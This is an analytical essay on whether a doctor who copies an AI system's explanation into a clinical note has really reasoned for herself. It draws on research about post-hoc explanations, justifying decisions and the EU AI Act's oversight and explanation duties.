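A clinician's note reads the same whether she worked out the reason herself or took it from the AI. To judge whether the reason is her own, it would help to know whether she looked at the film, whether she would have noticed if the AI's text had been false, and whether she could defend the reason without the system.

A doctor may have checked the film, be able to catch false findings, or be able to defend the AI's reason for a diagnosis, and any one of these can be true without the others. She may look at the film and still miss an error because she expects an opacity in that spot and mistakes ordinary lung markings for one. She may be good at catching false findings but unable to explain why this opacity should mean infection rather than fluid. A well-read student could give a textbook defence of pneumonia without having seen the film.

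A hospital could check whether a doctor opened the image, and a consultant could ask her to defend the diagnosis in the morning. The hardest thing to establish is whether she would have noticed a false claim in the AI's explanation, since that concerns something that didn't happen. The hospital would have to plant false sentences in test cases and count how many reached the notes.

It doesn't matter for any of this whether she thought of the reason first.

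### Reasons from colleagues and guidelines

Doctors could hardly work if they had to discover every reason themselves. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus on whether clinical AI must be explainable. They compare an unexplained AI output with a clinical guideline. About half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion without supporting evidence, yet doctors use them, weighing each one against what else they know about the patient.

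Hatherley and colleagues argue that a clinician can use a post-hoc explanation as evidence when she justifies a decision, particularly alongside information about who built the system, how well it performs and what its makers did to avoid bias. They add that human explanations can also be biased and encourage overconfidence. They cite a study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists working with an AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when they also saw heatmaps, a better result than Jabbour and colleagues found.

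On this view, the doctor makes the reason her own by understanding and endorsing it. It seems right that her reasons can come from others, since every doctor learned from someone else that an opacity can mean pneumonia. But the comparison with guidelines shows only that a doctor may borrow a rule, such as how to treat a patient who has a fever and a new opacity. It doesn't show that she may borrow an observation, such as the AI's finding about this man.

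Colleagues are a closer comparison, because doctors often rely on a radiologist's findings without looking at the film. They can write "radiology reports right lower lobe opacity", which tells the reader who looked. The junior doctor's unattributed note implies that she saw the opacity herself. If she didn't, the note is inaccurate, even if she endorses the reason.

Blackman and Veerapen doubt that explanations add much. They argue that when an AI recommends a treatment, a doctor with other relevant knowledge can justify her plan without the AI's explanation, while a doctor without that knowledge couldn't assess the explanation and would be relying on the system's track record anyway. Their argument leaves out a doctor who knows what an opacity looks like but has missed one. An explanation that mentions the opacity can direct her to it, and she can then confirm it herself. Similarly, physicians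 in Gaube and colleagues' second experiment did better with correct annotations.

### A reason that moved nobody

Now suppose the junior doctor didn't look at the X-ray. The model may have responded to the mark of a portable X-ray machine, and she responded to the word "pneumonia" on the screen. The note gives the opacity as the reason, though it influenced neither the model's output nor her decision.

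Babic and Cohen (2023) call explainable AI "fool's gold". They would rather people face the possible loss of accuracy from using models simple enough to understand. Two years earlier, *Beware explanations from AI*, which they wrote with two colleagues, cautioned against requiring explanations of opaque medical systems, because at present that means requiring post-hoc ones. Hatherley and colleagues summarise the charge as being that such explanations are rationalisations that give users a counterfeit understanding. They also mention an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues in which explanation methods produced reassuring explanations for untrained models.

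*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) shows that an explanation can fit one case but not another. Its example uses LIME, a method that explains one output by fitting a simple model around that case. An invented loan applicant, Steve, learns which facts in the simple model led to his refusal. That model would not fit another applicant, Stacey, because a straight line can touch a curve at one point but can't follow it everywhere.

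Babic and colleagues borrow a distinction from philosophy between a *motivating reason*, which actually moves someone to act, and a *normative reason*, which counts in favour of the act whether or not it moved anyone. In their example, John gives blood to find out whether he has a contagious disease. That explains his act but doesn't justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting other people at risk. Babic and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations are presented as giving motivating reasons but fail to do so, whereas a justification needs only normative ones.

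The distinction partly defends the junior doctor, because an opacity is evidence for pneumonia even if nobody acted on it. Babic and colleagues point out that an American appeals court reviews the reasons a trial judge wrote down and doesn't try to discover what motivated the judge. Her note might be acceptable by that standard.

But the same comparison counts against the junior doctor if she never looked at the film. Appeals courts generally accept a trial court's findings of fact, including its view of whether a witness was credible, often on the grounds that the trial judge saw the witness. "Right lower lobe opacity" is also a finding of fact, and the consultant who reads it the next morning will assume that she saw the film.

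An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose the consultant puts the chance of pneumonia at 30% before hearing about the film, and each independent report of an opacity multiplies the odds by four. The AI's report raises the chance to 63%, and a second report from the junior doctor raises it to 87%. If the junior doctor copied the AI, the second report added no evidence, and the consultant's estimate is 24 points too high.

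Hatherley and colleagues accept that a good justification need not match the real reason, but they see a problem with insincere ones. They imagine a manager who rejects a technical improvement for lack of money when he is really worried about his own role. The lack of money may be a good reason, but he would still refuse if the money became available. In the same way, a radiologist might report the next day that the opacity cited in a doctor's note was only a fold of skin. A doctor who had prescribed antibiotics because of the opacity would reconsider them, but one who had relied on the AI might not, although anyone reading her note would expect her to.

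### Reasons for either decision

A doctor who checks a reason and finds it true may still have learned little if she could have found an equally true reason for the opposite decision. In *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, Zhou and Joachims (2023) measured how often this happens with predictions of reoffending. They used records of 6,172 people from Broward County, Florida, whom the courts had assessed with COMPAS, a commercial risk tool.

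Their program searched for statements such as "people with this charge and this record reoffend significantly less often than the whole group". Each statement used up to three facts from the person's charge and criminal record, never race, sex or age, and had to pass a significance test on 4,937 past cases. The researchers then used the statements to defend decisions about the other 1,235 people. Four systems made those decisions: COMPAS, a system that ranked people by race, one with perfect knowledge of who would reoffend, and one that chose at random.

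| System making the decisions | Decisions with a usable justification | People the justification fitted who got the same decision | The same, with race allowed in justifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 92% | 67% | 69% |
| Ranking by race | 88% | 62% | 92% |
| Perfect knowledge | 92% | 67% | 68% |
| Random choice | 83% | 50% | 50% |

For 850 of the 1,235 people (69%), the program found one justification for "high risk" and another for "low risk". Zhou and Joachims attribute this to the number of combinations the program tried, since some groups will look unusual by chance. A defendant who sees a single justification can't tell how many combinations the program tried. Both justifications can also be sound. Someone may have a minor charge, which goes with less reoffending, and a long record, which goes with more.

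The justifications still had some value. A reason is worth more when someone has looked for the opposite reason and failed to find it. For the other 385 people, the program could find support for only one answer, and that answer matched what the person later did in 283 cases (74%).

People who can compare many decisions are in a better position than one defendant, because they can check whether a justification also fits people who got the opposite decision. Even so, the official justifications made the race-based system look only slightly worse than COMPAS (62% against 67%). The race-based system stood out when the researchers, acting as auditors, wrote their own justifications and allowed race in them. They needed the decisions for this but no explanations from the decision-maker. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, who studies machine learning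 in health care, thinks people should use explanations to audit systems for flaws and biases, because advice that seems transparent can make its readers overconfident.

Zhou and Joachims simulated a decision-maker acting in bad faith, and no real defendant judged the justifications. A company selling X-ray software has no obvious reason to defend wrong diagnoses, but Kayser and colleagues' system could also generate a fluent reason for whatever answer it had selected.

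An opacity in the right lower lobe could be pneumonia, fluid or a collapsed lobe. The junior doctor could open the X-ray, confirm the opacity and record it honestly, but her note would still give little reason to favour pneumonia over the alternatives. To defend the diagnosis, she has to explain what counts against those alternatives. She could easily prepare by asking the system for its best case for heart failure and checking whether that also fits the X-ray.

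### Accuracy in place of reasons

Some philosophers think the doctor shouldn't need the AI's reason at all. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes and replies to their position. Alex London argues that medicine has often lacked any theory of why its treatments work, so doctors should prefer the more accurate system to the more explainable one. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue that a doctor can justifiably trust a result that comes from a reliable process. The doctor on call could then write "AI flagged pneumonia; fever and cough", which includes no borrowed observation, and refer anyone who asked to the system's test results.

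Blackman and Veerapen add a mathematical argument that the best explainable algorithm can equal but never beat the best algorithm overall, because explainable algorithms are a subset of all algorithms. This is correct, but hospitals choose among the products on sale, and patient outcomes also depend on how doctors use those products.

Babic and colleagues argue that accuracy isn't enough. They imagine Tom, a patient placed low in the queue for a kidney. Explaining how the model works wouldn't tell him whether his place was fair. He needs moral reasons, such as how much each patient needs a kidney and how likely each transplant is to succeed, and a commitment that race plays no part. They conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model without being able to understand it. The argument suits decisions about who gets what, but it helps less with the man with the cough, who wants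 to know what is wrong with him.

They also doubt that machines should write the justifications, because choosing between moral principles is a job for people. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, define justifiability differently, as an algorithm's ability to provide understanding of why its decision is correct. Savulescu co-wrote both papers. On the second definition, a sentence about an opacity might be what a good system should supply, provided the sentence is true and supports the diagnosis.

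Buijsman replies that an accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions. In one study he cites, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive with help from an 86% accurate AI. They got 53.9% right, compared with 55.5% for people working without it, because they kept their own answer in 72% of the cases where the AI disagreed. In another, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates, and those with an 85% accurate AI put in less effort and did worse than those with a 75% accurate one.

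He also argues that people need reasons in order to correct mistakes. A patient may accept every fact in his record and still dispute the doctor's conclusion, but he can't do that unless someone tells him the reasoning. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, likewise hold that people need access to a decision's rationale to contest it, and that information about the system isn't enough. A copied reason can be of some use here. If the note cites an opacity, another doctor can look for it on the film, whereas "AI flagged pneumonia" gives her nothing specific to check.

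Buijsman's argument is weakest where it moves from the claim that accuracy isn't enough to the claim that explanations will help. He acknowledges that feature scores and similar methods have shown little or no benefit. He takes this as a sign that they don't make the systems understandable, and bases his hopes for better explanations on a few studies, including the maze experiments. He may be right, but professionals have hardly tested this in their own work. He also concedes that if an opaque system led to better results despite these problems, the argument from outcomes would give no reason to reject it.

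His practical proposal is more persuasive. He wants AI used in ways that let people explain the final decision without mentioning the AI. One system for sepsis suggests possible diagnoses and further tests, and the doctor then bases her conclusion on test results she knows how to read. In a Swedish breast-screening study, a radiologist and an AI read each mammogram independently, and either could trigger follow-up. At a health insurer, an AI approves straightforward claims, and employees assess the rest without its help.

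For the man with the cough, such a system might suggest a blood test for heart failure. The doctor would then have the result as her reason, with no AI-written finding to copy. As Buijsman notes, the design assumes that she can still judge which tests he needs. An AI that never suggests the right test could also mislead her, and nothing in the notes would show it.

### What EU law asks for

The main duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Article 13 requires their makers to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires oversight by people who are able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly and override it. Article 86 lets people who suffer a significant adverse effect from certain decisions ask for a clear and meaningful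 explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

None of these articles requires a professional to check a particular reason against the case. Article 14 comes closest, because it requires that she be able to do so. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, it also requires, with some exceptions, that two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but they are confirming the match rather than the reason for it.

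Article 86 requires organisations to explain the AI's role in a decision as well as the reasons for it, so a lender who passed off a copied reason as her own judgement would not comply. The article applies to a list of uses that includes credit scoring and recruitment. Most diagnostic software counts as high-risk under a different part of the Act, so the man with the cough probably couldn't invoke Article 86.

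The high-risk duties also do not apply until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, because an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). Once they apply, a hospital could probably satisfy Article 14 by training its doctors about overreliance and letting them override the system, without finding out whether the junior doctor had opened the film.
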